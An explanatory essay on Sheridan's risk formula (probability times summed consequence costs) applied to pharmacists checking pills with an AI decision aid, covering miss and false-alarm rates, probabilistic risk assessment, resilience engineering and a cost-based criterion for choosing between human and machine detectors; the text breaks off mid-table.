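# Risk as Probability Times Consequence in Human–Automation Interaction: Sheridan's Formulation and the Cost of Errors

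## Errors, costs and the pharmacist's check

In medication verification, a pharmacist confirms that the pills in a filled bottle match the prescription before the bottle leaves the pharmacy. Zheng, Rowell and colleagues (2023) describe the routine in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*. Staff enter the prescription into a computer, which produces a label. Someone takes the drug from the shelf by its National Drug Code (the number that identifies a drug product in the United States), counts the pills and puts them into the labeled bottle. The pharmacist then compares the pills' marking, color, shape and quantity with a reference. This check is difficult because many pills are small and look nearly alike, and pharmacists work long shifts with frequent interruptions. Barcode scanners help only in part because they identify the package on the shelf, and the pills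 in the bottle may be different.

An image-recognition program can make the same comparison from a photograph. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed US pharmacists used such a program in a simulated version of the task. Each pharmacist saw a reference picture of the prescribed pill beside a picture of the filled bottle and clicked "accept" or "reject". For 100 of the bottles, the screen also showed four checkboxes. If all four were green, the program recommended accepting the bottle; otherwise it recommended rejecting it. The pharmacist was free to disagree, so the program was a decision aid, a machine that advises the person who makes the final decision.

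The pharmacist and the aid are a small case for studying human–automation interaction, or how people work with machines that take over part of a task. Both make mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, defines risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by the summed costs of its consequences. To assess risk by this definition, a pharmacy would need to know how much harm the mistakes do as well as how many there are.

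### Four outcomes

A bottle holds either the right pills or the wrong ones, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Of the 100 bottles in the experiment, 24 held the wrong pills. The aid recommended rejecting 22 of these (correct rejections) and accepting the other 2 (misses). The remaining 76 bottles held the right pills. The aid recommended accepting 60 of these (correct acceptances) and rejecting the other 16 (false alarms).

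The same terms apply to any detector. A miss is a failure to report a fault that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a fault that is absent. The term "correct rejection" can confuse readers of the experiments, because it means accepting a right fill. Researchers take these categories from signal detection theory and treat the wrong fill as the "signal" that the checker has to find, so a correct rejection occurs when there is no signal and the detector reports none.

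A false alarm takes up time. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pharmacist who follows one has to verify again, or refill, a bottle that was ready to go. If the pharmacist goes along with a miss, the patient takes home the wrong drug. If nobody notices, the error stays out of any count based on the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Subchapter B*, which defines a dispensing error as a mistake discovered after the patient has taken possession of the drug.

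Raw counts grow with the number of bottles, so researchers usually work with rates:

- The **miss rate** is the number of misses divided by the number of wrong fills. For the aid it is 2/24, or 8.3 percent.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right fills: 16/76, or 21.1 percent.
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which a fault is present: 24/100, or 24 percent.
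- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the checker gets right: (22 + 60)/100, or 82 percent.

The denominators matter. Two misses in 100 bottles can look like a miss rate of 2 percent, but only 24 of those bottles gave the aid any chance to miss. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = 1 − [*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

For the aid, the part in brackets is 0.24 × 0.083 + 0.76 × 0.211, which comes to 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18.

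None of these figures estimates how such software would perform in a working pharmacy. Kim and colleagues chose the 24 percent base rate to match earlier research, and they set the accuracy at 82 percent so that the aid would seem useful but still make enough errors to study. In the 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues reported that their model was 98.5 percent accurate, then lowered the accuracy to about 79 percent by selecting more of the images it got wrong.

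The proportion of the aid's rejections that are correct depends on the base rate of wrong pills. Suppose that the aid kept its miss rate and false-alarm rate but moved to a pharmacy where only 10 bottles in 1,000 held the wrong pills. It would catch about 9 of the 10, but it would also reject about 208 of the 990 good bottles. Only around 4 percent of its rejections would be correct, against 58 percent (22 of 38) in the experiment, and a pharmacist there would soon learn to expect that a rejection means nothing. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists the neglect of base rates among the characteristic biases of human decision makers.

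A low base rate also makes high accuracy easy to achieve. In that second pharmacy, a checker that accepted every bottle without looking would be 99 percent accurate but would never catch a wrong fill.

Accuracy can mislead even when the base rate stays the same. The table compares the aid from the experiment with a hypothetical checker given the same 100 bottles.

| | Aid in the experiment | Invented checker |
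|---|---|---|
| Wrong fills rejected | 22 | 8 |
| Misses | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | 16 | 2 |
| Right fills accepted | 60 | 74 |
| Miss rate | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |

Each makes 18 errors, but the invented checker lets through eight times as many wrong bottles. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts misses and false alarms equally.

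### Expected value

Treating the two errors differently requires weighting each one. The standard way to do this is with expected value, the average result per case over a long run. To calculate it, one multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products.

Take a bottle that can go one of two ways. Nine times in ten the check goes smoothly and takes one minute. One time in ten something looks off, and sorting it out takes ten minutes. The expected time per bottle is

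0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 minutes.

A pharmacy that checks 1,000 bottles should plan for about 1,900 minutes of work, even though no single bottle takes 1.9 minutes. More than half of that time will go to the awkward tenth of the bottles. When the outcomes are losses, the same sum gives an expected cost, and the loss that follows from each event is its consequence cost. Losses can be measured in money, time, injury or any other unit, as long as the same unit is used throughout.

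Suppose, using made-up prices, that a false alarm costs $5 of staff time, a miss costs $500 and a correct decision costs nothing, and that the pharmacy does whatever the checker recommends. Based on the table above, the aid's errors over 100 bottles cost 2 × $500 + 16 × $5 = $1,080, or $10.80 a bottle. The invented checker's errors cost 16 × $500 + 2 × $5 = $8,010, or $80.10 a bottle. If a miss cost only $5, the same as a false alarm, both checkers' errors would cost 90 cents a bottle. Ranking checkers by accuracy therefore implicitly assumes that a miss and a false alarm cost the same, which is very hard to believe in a pharmacy.

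### Who does the deciding

Two researchers did much to develop the idea of using this arithmetic to divide work between people and machines. One of them, Sheridan, was a professor of engineering and applied psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed the Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. The Volpe Center's *Thomas B. Sheridan*, a short biography from the US transportation research center where he was also a fellow, lists air, space and undersea robotics, nuclear power, medical systems and arms control among his subjects. His interest began when he served as an experimental subject in centrifuge and ejection-seat rides at an Air Force laboratory, which he recalls in the *Fellow Profile* he wrote for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES).

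Raja Parasuraman (who died in 2015) came to the subject through research on attention. He trained in electrical engineering and then in psychology, and according to George Mason University's *In Memoriam* (2015) he studied how attention, memory and vigilance affect people's performance with automated systems. His list of contributions for HFES includes using signal detection theory to explain why people get worse at spotting things during a long watch, and experiments on trust in automation and complacency about it.

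Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion depends on each candidate's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the prior probability (base rate) of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

That paper builds on Sheridan's older idea of supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the task and steps in when needed. According to Sheridan and Nadler, automation gives the person a different job, which is to plan the action, program the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when it fails or reaches its limits, and learn from experience. Designers sometimes assume instead that automation removes people, and human error with them, from a system, and Sheridan and Nadler call this the root problem.

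One of the accidents they review shows how monitoring can fail. In February 1985, near the end of a tiring flight from Taipei, a China Airlines 747 lost its rightmost engine and began to roll right. The autopilot tried to counter by rolling left. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, and he did not notice the turned control wheel, the sideslip or the loss of speed, which were the few signs of how strongly the autopilot was compensating. Eventually the right wing dropped. The pilot switched to manual, regained control at 9,500 feet and landed safely at San Francisco. In the pharmacy's terms, the supervisor missed a fault that had been present for some time.

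A supervisor's workload depends on what the machine may do without being asked. Sheridan and Nadler reproduce a scale of eight levels, which Sheridan had helped to draw up in the 1970s. At the lowest level, the computer offers no assistance. At higher levels, it suggests alternatives, or selects one and carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Near the top, it acts and then informs the person, and at the highest level it acts without involving the person at all. The checkbox aid is low on this scale because it selects an answer but nothing happens to the bottle until the pharmacist clicks.

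Zheng and colleagues presented a focus group of eight pharmacists with three ways to divide the checking between pharmacist and program. In the first, the pharmacist checks the bottle, and the program then checks the pharmacist's work and raises an alert only if it finds a discrepancy. In the second, much as in the experiment, the program checks first and the pharmacist then approves or rejects the bottle. In both, the program only advises. In the third, the program verifies prescriptions by itself and involves a pharmacist only when its confidence is low, so most bottles would go out on the program's decision alone.

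The September 2024 text of *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 291.32* lists the final check before delivery among the duties that only a pharmacist may perform. Yet NACDS (2018), the trade association of American chain drugstores, reported that the Texas pharmacy board had adopted amendments allowing automated checking devices to satisfy the final verification requirement.

If a machine acts alone, its misses are the pharmacy's misses. If it only advises, the pharmacist may catch the 2 wrong bottles that the aid would have passed, and may overrule some or all of its 16 false alarms. The pharmacist may also follow bad advice on a bottle they would have judged correctly without help. The counts of 22, 2, 16 and 60 therefore describe the quality of the recommendations. They do not measure how many wrong bottles would have reached patients, because that depends on how the pharmacists used the recommendations.

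The eight pharmacists in the focus group leaned toward a mixture, with the machine verifying low-risk medications under supervision and pharmacists staying closely involved with high-risk ones. They wanted human attention where a missed error would do the most harm, which is a judgment about consequences. But they struggled to agree on how to quantify the risk of dispensing the wrong medication, or when a person should step in. Kim and colleagues make a similar judgment, also without a figure. They write that false alarms may cause minor disruptions while misses could lead to dispensing errors, and conclude that an aid should lean toward flagging.

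How far the aid should lean toward false alarms depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that figure is missing. Suppose the experimental aid were replaced with one that makes 5 misses and 5 false alarms on the same 100 bottles. Errors would fall from 18 to 10 and accuracy would rise from 82 to 90 percent, but the aid would pass 5 wrong bottles instead of 2. Someone who counts errors would call the new aid an improvement, while someone thinking about the three extra patients might disagree. The counts cannot settle the disagreement, because the two people differ about how serious a miss is. The general question is what error counts can show about safety when nobody has said how serious each kind of error is.

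## Sheridan's definition of risk and its limits

To say how serious an error is, someone has to list what follows from it and put a cost on each item. Sheridan's definition of risk, written in symbols, joins that list to the probability of the error:

R = *p* × Σ*C*

Here *p* is the probability of the event, each *C* is a consequence cost, and Σ means "add them up". The result is in units of cost per case, such as dollars per bottle or injuries per flight.

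In everyday speech, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause or its probability, but in formal analysis it means an expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Sheridan (2008), in *Risk, Human Error, and System Resilience*, reviews the tradition of safety analysis that this definition belongs to. The article's abstract gives no formula, but *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) states it for automated vehicles. In an example from a Google patent, a car could move into the left lane to get a better view of a traffic signal, but the move brings a small chance of a crash. Multiplying the cost of each possible mishap by its probability gives a penalty to weigh against the value of the better view.

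### Consequences that may not happen

The short formula works only if every consequence on the list is sure to follow from the event. Most are not. A patient who takes home the wrong pills may notice and bring them back, or may end up in the hospital. The formula then needs one more term:

R = *p* × Σ(*q* × *C*)

where *q* is the chance of each consequence once the event has occurred.

In a hypothetical pharmacy, 2 bottles in 1,000 reach a patient with the wrong pills, so *p* = 0.002. Every such bottle needs a replacement. One in ten of these patients visits a clinic, and one in 200 is hospitalized.

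| Consequence | Cost (*C*) | Chance after the event (*q*) | *q* × *C* | Cases in 100,000 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $20 | 1 | $20 | 200 |
| Clinic visit | $300 | 0.1 | $30 | 20 |
| Hospital stay | $15,000 | 0.005 | $75 | 1 |

The average wrong bottle costs $20 + $30 + $75 = $125, and the risk is 0.002 × $125 = $0.25 per bottle. Leaving out the *q* values gives 0.002 × $15,320 = $30.64, which is more than 120 times as much.

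The last column shows where the difference comes from. In 100,000 bottles the pharmacy makes 200 errors, which lead to 200 replacements, 20 clinic visits and one hospital stay. The total is $25,000, or 25 cents a bottle. Without the *q* values, the calculation counts 200 clinic visits and 200 hospital stays, and the total is just over $3 million. The short formula is correct if *C* is already an average cost, but anyone who reads "summed costs" as the listed prices added together will get the larger figure.

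The *q* values in the table add up to more than 1 because the same patient can need a replacement, a clinic visit and a hospital stay. The consequences don't have to be independent, since their average costs add up either way. But each *q* has to be the probability of a consequence given that the error has happened. A pharmacy whose records show one hospital stay per 100,000 bottles might wrongly enter 0.00001 for *q*. That figure already includes the probability of an error, so the calculation would apply that probability twice and shrink the hospital's share of the risk from 15 cents to a thirtieth of a cent.

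The hospital stay makes up 60 percent of the risk, yet it follows only 1 error in 200. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the risk would be 40 cents instead of 25. A pharmacy would have to trace a great many errors to tell those two chances apart, so the risk estimate depends most on the least certain number in the table.

### Where the product comes from

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for plants where they could not wait for accidents and count them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of smaller failures. A committee under Norman Rasmussen wrote a landmark PRA, the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Epstein's *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the committee used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of serious reactor accidents and their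 radiological consequences.

An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a broken pipe in a plant, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a branch to find how likely that sequence is. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces it back to the combinations of smaller faults that could produce it. To calculate the plant's risk, the analyst multiplies each branch's probability by its consequences and adds the results.

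*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives an example from the process industries. Four layers of protection stand between a disturbance and an accident, each with an assumed probability of failing: the control system (0.01), the operator's intervention (0.1), an automatic safety system (0.01) and manual shutdown (0.01). Multiplying these gives an accident probability of one in 10 million.

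Two of those four layers are people. Human reliability analysis is the branch of the subject that estimates their probabilities of error. It began in the 1960s by treating a person much like any other component in a fault tree, according to French and colleagues (2009) in *Human Reliability Analysis*. One well-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) credits to Swain and Guttmann. The analyst breaks a task into steps, assigns each step a probability of error, and adjusts it for "performance-shaping factors", conditions that make errors more or less likely.

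The adjustments can be large. A table in *InSight-R* (2025) gives a well-designed display a weight of 1, which leaves the error probability unchanged. An alarm that doesn't stand out from its background has a weight of 3 for errors of detection. If it is unclear which tasks belong to the person and which to the automation, the weight for errors in carrying out an action is 9, so a step that normally goes wrong once in 1,000 tries would go wrong nine times.

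Multiplying the probabilities along a branch is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. Suppose the operator who ignored the alarm in the process plant must also shut the plant down by hand, and someone who has ignored the alarm fails to shut it down half the time. The last factor is then 0.5 instead of 0.01, which makes the accident 50 times as likely, or one in 200,000. French and colleagues conclude that no method yet combines everything researchers know about individuals, teams and organizations into an overall assessment of risk.

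Medicine came late to the study of human error. Sheridan recalls in *Human error* that psychologists and reliability engineers took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, after accidents such as the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island, the gas release at Bhopal and the collision of two 747s at Tenerife. American medicine remained reluctant to join them because public scrutiny of its errors could expose it to lawsuits. A pharmacy that wants to estimate *p* and *q* therefore has less of a tradition to draw on than a nuclear plant does.

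### Splitting the probability in two

In the pharmacy case, *p* covers two things that have to happen in turn. Someone fills the bottle wrongly, and then the check lets it through. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two. They write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, where the vertical bar means "given". E[S | H] is the average severity of the loss once harm has occurred.

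Automation level ranges from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly anyone would detect a failure. A system that needs a person's approval scores 0.5 for authority. If its failures are hard enough to spot that it scores 0.9 for detection, its automation level is 0.9.

The derivation takes three steps. First, without harm there is no loss, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. Second, harm comes only through a failure, so its probability is the chance of a failure at this automation level times the chance that the failure turns into harm. Third, Srivastava and Sah assume that the automation level does not affect the chance of a failure, so they write that chance simply as P(F). They call the framework Bayesian, although these steps use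 only the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities. They use Bayes' rule later, to update the chance that a failure turns into harm as incidents accumulate.

The invented pharmacy fits this form. If staff fill 1 bottle in 100 wrongly and the check passes 1 in 5 of those, the probability that a bottle is wrong and passes the check is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the severity is the $125 from the table. Halving the filling errors would save as much as halving the share that the check passes. The split is useful mainly because it lets a pharmacy choose whichever is cheaper.

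Srivastava and Sah illustrate the calculation with a hypothetical lender that uses software to make 1,000 credit decisions a month. The software fails in 3 percent of decisions, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With high automation, 85 percent of failures cause harm, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. With human review, only 15 percent cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. On these figures, review reduces expected losses by $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000.

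Whether the level of automation leaves P(F) unchanged depends first on what "failure" means. If it means a wrong output from software that stays the same, the assumption is close to true by construction. The checkbox aid in the pharmacists' experiment would have given the same 18 wrong recommendations on the same pictures whether or not a pharmacist could overrule it. If failure means a wrong fill by the staff, the assumption may not hold, because staff may work less carefully once they know a machine checks every bottle.

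Srivastava and Sah themselves give two reasons to doubt the assumption. Organizations may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which would lower P(F). A system that handles more decisions may also meet more unusual cases, which would raise it. They leave the measurements to future work, so the assumption rests on the argument that one team in a company builds the model and another decides how much freedom to give it.

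Experiments on people who get advice from a machine are a harder test. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue samples, some with help from a biased AI. On the ten samples where the bias mattered, assisted participants made 2.21 errors on average, against 0.69 for those who worked alone. The gap was wider in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. On samples where the simulated system gave wrong advice, people working alone erred 4 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those who got the advice and 32 percent for those who also received information about AI error. On another set of difficult samples, the advice reduced errors from 13 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

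If "failure" means a person's wrong judgment, these results contradict the assumption, because the probability of failure changed a great deal when the automation was introduced. If it means the machine's wrong advice, the assumption still holds and the effect belongs in the middle term, P(H | F, A). Even on this more charitable reading, error rates measured without the machine may be a poor guide to the middle term. A manager who found that reviewers had a 4 percent error rate without the machine might expect them to let through 4 percent of its mistakes, but in this experiment they let through about a third.

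A false assumption doesn't always change the decision. In the lending example, if human review somehow made failures more common, review would still be cheaper until its failure rate passed 15.7 percent, more than five times the assumed 3 percent. If the lender instead tested the automated version much more carefully, full automation would become cheaper only once its failure rate fell below about 0.8 percent. The advantage of review in this example is large enough that a fairly bad violation of the assumption wouldn't change the ranking, but if the gap were narrower, a small violation could reverse it.

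Srivastava and Sah's main case shows a similar problem with the severity term. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah propose a switch that would halt trading within five minutes, along with human approval of unusual orders. They assume that these controls would cut the chance of harm to 0.15, for an expected loss of about $74 million. But the switch would only limit the loss, which would have reached about $49 million after five minutes if it grew at an even rate. The switch therefore reduces severity, which their model holds fixed across automation levels. They list this as an open question, and *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* cites work by Onnasch and colleagues reporting that automation errors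 have their worst consequences at the highest levels of automation.

The Knight figures also include an unreliable estimate. Srivastava and Sah divide the $440 million loss by a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the installation had a 98 percent chance of failing. This treats one actual loss as if it were an average. A single large loss doesn't show that the failure was likely beforehand, just as a house burning down doesn't show that the fire was likely.

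All of this has a simple repair, which is to let automation level affect every term:

E[Loss | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, A]

This version does not assume independence or a fixed severity, but it requires measuring all three quantities again at each level of automation.

### Averages and rare disasters

Multiplying probability by consequence loses information even when both are measured perfectly. The invented pharmacy has a risk of 25 cents a bottle because it makes many small errors. A second pharmacy that makes no ordinary errors, but has a one-in-100-million chance per bottle of an event that costs $25 million, has the same risk. Over a million bottles, the first pharmacy will make about 2,000 errors, while the second has a 99 percent chance of making none. The second pharmacy could therefore have years of clean records without its risk being any lower than the first's.

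Epstein, a risk analyst, objects to the product for this kind of reason. He holds that risk is likelihood and consequence together, "not a simple multiplication". Following Garrick and Kaplan, he describes an event by a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence, and keeps the three separate. For a chemical store, the scenario might be that someone drops a canister from two meters, the likelihood "not very likely", and the consequence a broken drum, a spill to clean up and no deaths. Some official definitions don't specify a product either. The machinery safety standard ISO 12100, which *How Can I Trust You?* quotes, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and the severity of harm, which leaves open how to combine them.

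Epstein worries that an organization will accept the possibility of a severe accident once its probability falls below some threshold, perhaps one in a million, and spend its effort on everything else. His colleague Herb Hecht had found that in well-tested software, rarely used code fails more often than frequently used code, and that failures from rare conditions do more damage. Epstein believes the same holds for well-run plants. Suppose a plant has 99 minor accidents for every severe one, and good management eliminates 90 of the minor ones. The next accident then has a 10 percent chance of being severe, up from 1 percent, and the staff have had less practice with accidents of any kind.

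The plant is still safer than it was, and the product correctly reflects this, because the probability of an accident has fallen by much more than the average cost of one has risen. Someone who faces the same gamble many times and can pay for the worst result, such as a large insurer, has good reason to go by the average. Going by the average becomes a problem when the organization could not survive the worst result. Knight Capital used up nearly all its capital, and another firm took it over. For a company in that position, the last $100 million of losses does more harm than the first.

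An analyst can allow for this by adding the cost of ruin to *C*, which is the best defense of the formula. But this puts a difficult judgment inside a number that looks like a price, where other people may not notice it. Printing the full table of probabilities and costs beside the product would show readers which ones produced the 25 cents. Decision makers can also use criteria other than expected value, such as guarding against the worst case.

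### What to count and who pays

Adding costs requires a common unit, which many harms lack. Srivastava and Sah note that comparing automation across industries requires putting financial losses, days of patient harm and hours of downtime on one scale. The hypothetical pharmacy example avoided this problem by pricing a hospital stay at what the hospital charges, but that price leaves out the pain, the fear and the chance that the patient never fully recovers.

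One reply is to stop before pricing the consequences. The pharmacy can report that 100,000 bottles lead to 200 replacements, 20 clinic visits and one hospital stay. If a new checking procedure lowers all three figures and takes no extra time or money, it is better however the outcomes are valued. But most procedures do take time or money. Suppose a second check would prevent the hospital stay but take 500 hours of staff time. A manager who declines it has implicitly judged that avoiding the stay is worth less than those 500 hours. Refusing to set a price therefore doesn't avoid the comparison, and stating one at least lets other people dispute it. Still, a price implied by a manager's choices isn't necessarily fair, and multiplying it by a probability won't settle a disagreement about what a patient's suffering is worth.

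The sum also does not show who pays. In the invented case, the pharmacy replaces the pills, while the patient or an insurer pays for the clinic and the hospital. The pharmacy's share of the risk is 0.002 × $20, or 4 cents out of 25. A device that prevented every error for 10 cents a bottle would save more than it cost, but a pharmacy that counted only its own money would not buy it. The lending example of Srivastava and Sah has the same gap. Their $50,000 covers fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation. It excludes the loss to an applicant who misses a house purchase because the software failed, unless a regulator or a court makes the lender pay.

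A defender of the definition can answer that it refers to "summed costs" without limiting them to the pharmacy's, so an analyst who leaves out the patient has misapplied the formula and can correct the total by adding everyone's losses. This seems right, but once the patient's losses are in the total, a large enough saving for the pharmacy can outweigh them, and the patient has no say in the exchange. A separate total for each party would show when this happens, but whether the exchange is acceptable is a question of fairness, which expected cost doesn't measure.

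### Events that nobody has listed

Every calculation so far began with an event that someone had already thought of, and Sheridan criticizes probabilistic risk analysis on this point. He credits the method with mathematical rigor in generalizing from past errors to a system's weak spots, but he finds prediction "problematical" for two reasons.

One reason is that the definition of an error is arbitrary, which makes it hard to infer a valid probability of error. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a similar complaint about "arbitrary and subjective methods of assigning events to categories". In the invented pharmacy, staff fill 1 percent of bottles wrongly, but only 0.2 percent of all bottles are wrong and reach a patient. A log of every wrong fill would therefore give an error rate five times as high as a count under the Texas rule, which includes an error only once the patient has the drug.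 Both figures would be correct, but an analyst who put the first into a formula meant for the second would overstate the risk fivefold.

The other reason is that the conditions of future accidents will probably differ from those of past ones. A pharmacy may have ten years of records of tired people confusing white tablets, but those records are little help in predicting how a camera will behave when a manufacturer changes the coating on a pill.

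Epstein uses the term "unexampled events" for accidents without a precedent. These include events that nobody imagined, familiar events that coincide in a way nobody expected (as happened to the operators at Three Mile Island), and events that analysts imagined but dismissed as too improbable to deserve attention. The formula can include the third kind, even if the estimate of *p* is poor. But nobody can estimate *p* for an event that nobody has imagined, so it is left out of the sum, as though its risk were zero.

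The best defense of the numbers is that an incomplete list is still useful. Furuta, who works on resilience, grants that conventional efforts to assess and prevent risks have made people's lives far safer. Epstein calls the numerical results of modern nuclear assessments "highly suspect" and says the models have become too large for anyone to review. He would still keep them, because he thinks the value lies in building the model, when people learn how their plant behaves by arguing over what could go wrong and how likely it is. An analyst can also add a line for "anything else" with a guessed probability. This at least reminds readers that the list is incomplete, though there is very little evidence for the guess.

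Resilience engineering starts from the events that the list leaves out. It aims to design systems and organizations that can adapt to and recover from trouble, including trouble that nobody anticipated. Patriarca (2021) links its beginnings to a 2004 symposium in Söderköping, Sweden. *Resilience Engineering* contrasts the approach with tabulating errors and calculating failure probabilities. It describes an accident as a breakdown in the adjustments that people constantly make to cope with a complicated world, whereas a conventional analyst would look for the part that failed.

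Hollnagel (2010) goes further. He argues that normal work varies all the time and that the same variation produces both successes and accidents, whereas a fault tree assumes that each element either works or fails. A pharmacist who skips a step to serve a waiting patient will usually save time and do no harm. But when two similar bottles stand side by side, a pharmacist who takes the same shortcut may dispense the wrong drug. If Hollnagel is right, the pharmacist has no fixed probability of failure for an analyst to look up.

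Sheridan describes resilience engineering as concerned with anticipating future events, mitigating them and preparing for a graceful recovery. He concludes that it complements traditional error analysis and advises using both, although in his judgment resilience engineering "has yet to provide useful quantification and operational methods".

The criticism about methods has lost some of its force since 2008. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* lists the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel developed to trace how variations in normal work combine, among the most widely used systemic methods of accident analysis. The criticism about numbers is harder to answer. Epstein points out that resilience can be observed only after a disruption, just as an engineer has to strike a material to learn how it springs back, so an organization that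 has never faced a crisis can't easily tell whether it is resilient or has only been lucky.

The movement has also drawn sharper criticism. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticizes all "new view" approaches, including resilience engineering and Hollnagel's "Safety-II". Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that Hollnagel's description of traditional safety engineering does not match what safety engineers do. If she is right, the two schools differ less than resilience engineers suggest, and Sheridan's advice to combine them is easier to follow.

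Both approaches support measures that limit the damage after something has gone wrong. A switch that stops all trading would have helped Knight Capital whatever the fault in its software. A pharmacy could telephone each patient the day after a new prescription and ask what the pills look like. Suppose these calls cut the chance of a hospital stay after a wrong bottle from 0.005 to 0.002. By Sheridan's definition, they would save 0.002 × 0.003 × $15,000, or 9 cents a bottle, which the pharmacy could compare with the cost of the calls. The calls might also catch a kind of error that nobody at the pharmacy has thought of yet, but nobody can calculate how much that would add to the savings.

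## Choosing between a person and a machine by expected cost

For decades, engineers divided work between people and machines by starting from lists of what each does well. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints the best-known list, which Paul Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines are better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks precisely and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever is better at it. Critics complained that the list was too general and had no numbers. It is little help in deciding whether a pharmacist or a machine should check pill bottles, because the job requires both recognizing patterns, which people do better, and repeating a routine all day, which machines do better.

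Sheridan and Parasuraman offer a calculation for choosing between a person and automation to detect failures. It uses the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the base rate of failures, and the costs and benefits of the four possible outcomes. They treat the base rate, costs and benefits as the same whichever detector is used, so only the error rates differ between the two.

### The inequality

In this section *p* is the base rate. A detector with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f has an expected cost per bottle of

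p × [m × C_miss + (1 − m) × C_catch] + (1 − p) × [f × C_false + (1 − f) × C_pass]

C_miss and C_false are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. C_catch is the cost of rejecting a wrong bottle, C_pass is the cost of accepting a right one, and a benefit counts as a negative cost. The first bracket covers wrong bottles and the second covers right ones. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

p × C_catch + (1 − p) × C_pass + p × m × (C_miss − C_catch) + (1 − p) × f × (C_false − C_pass)

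The first two terms are the expected cost of using a perfect detector. They contain no error rates, so they are the same for the person and the machine and don't affect the comparison. The other two terms include only the extra cost of errors. If a miss costs $1,005 and refilling a wrong bottle costs $5, the extra cost of a miss is $1,000.

To keep the algebra short, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. With A for automation and H for human, the automation is cheaper when

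p × m_A × C_miss + (1 − p) × f_A × C_false < p × m_H × C_miss + (1 − p) × f_H × C_false

Each of these four terms is a risk by Sheridan's definition. For example, p × m_A is the probability that a bottle is wrong and the machine accepts it, and C_miss is the total cost of what follows, with each consequence weighted by its probability. The expected cost of a detector is therefore the sum of two risks, one for each kind of error.

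*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the same multiplication to a decision in an industrial control room. An alert indicates that a milk container is empty. The operator can start the cleaning process, which loses 5,040 shekels if there is still milk inside, or send someone to inspect the container, which wastes 750 shekels if it is empty. When the operator also believes that the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. Inspecting then has an expected cost of almost 750 shekels, while cleaning has an expected cost of well under one shekel. The operator should therefore clean, even though a wrong cleaning costs nearly seven times as much as a wasted inspection. The alert is so reliable that the operator should clean even when they suspect it is false.

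Collecting the terms for each kind of error in the inequality gives

(1 − p)(f_A − f_H) × C_false < p(m_H − m_A) × C_miss

If the machine misses less and raises more false alarms, the left side is the cost of its extra false alarms and the right side is the saving from its fewer misses. Dividing both sides by C_false and by p(m_H − m_A) shows that the machine is cheaper when the cost ratio, C_miss/C_false, is greater than

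(1 − p)(f_A − f_H) / [p(m_H − m_A)]

This is the break-even cost ratio, the number of extra false alarms the pharmacy accepts for each miss it avoids. If the machine instead misses more and raises fewer false alarms, both differences change sign and the formula still gives a positive number, but the machine then has the lower expected cost when the cost ratio is below the break-even value.

### Ten thousand bottles

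Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 bottles and 1 percent are wrong. The person misses 10 percent of the wrong bottles and falsely rejects 1 percent of the right ones. The machine misses 3 percent and falsely rejects 4 percent. These figures are invented.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 100 wrong bottles) | 10 | 3 |
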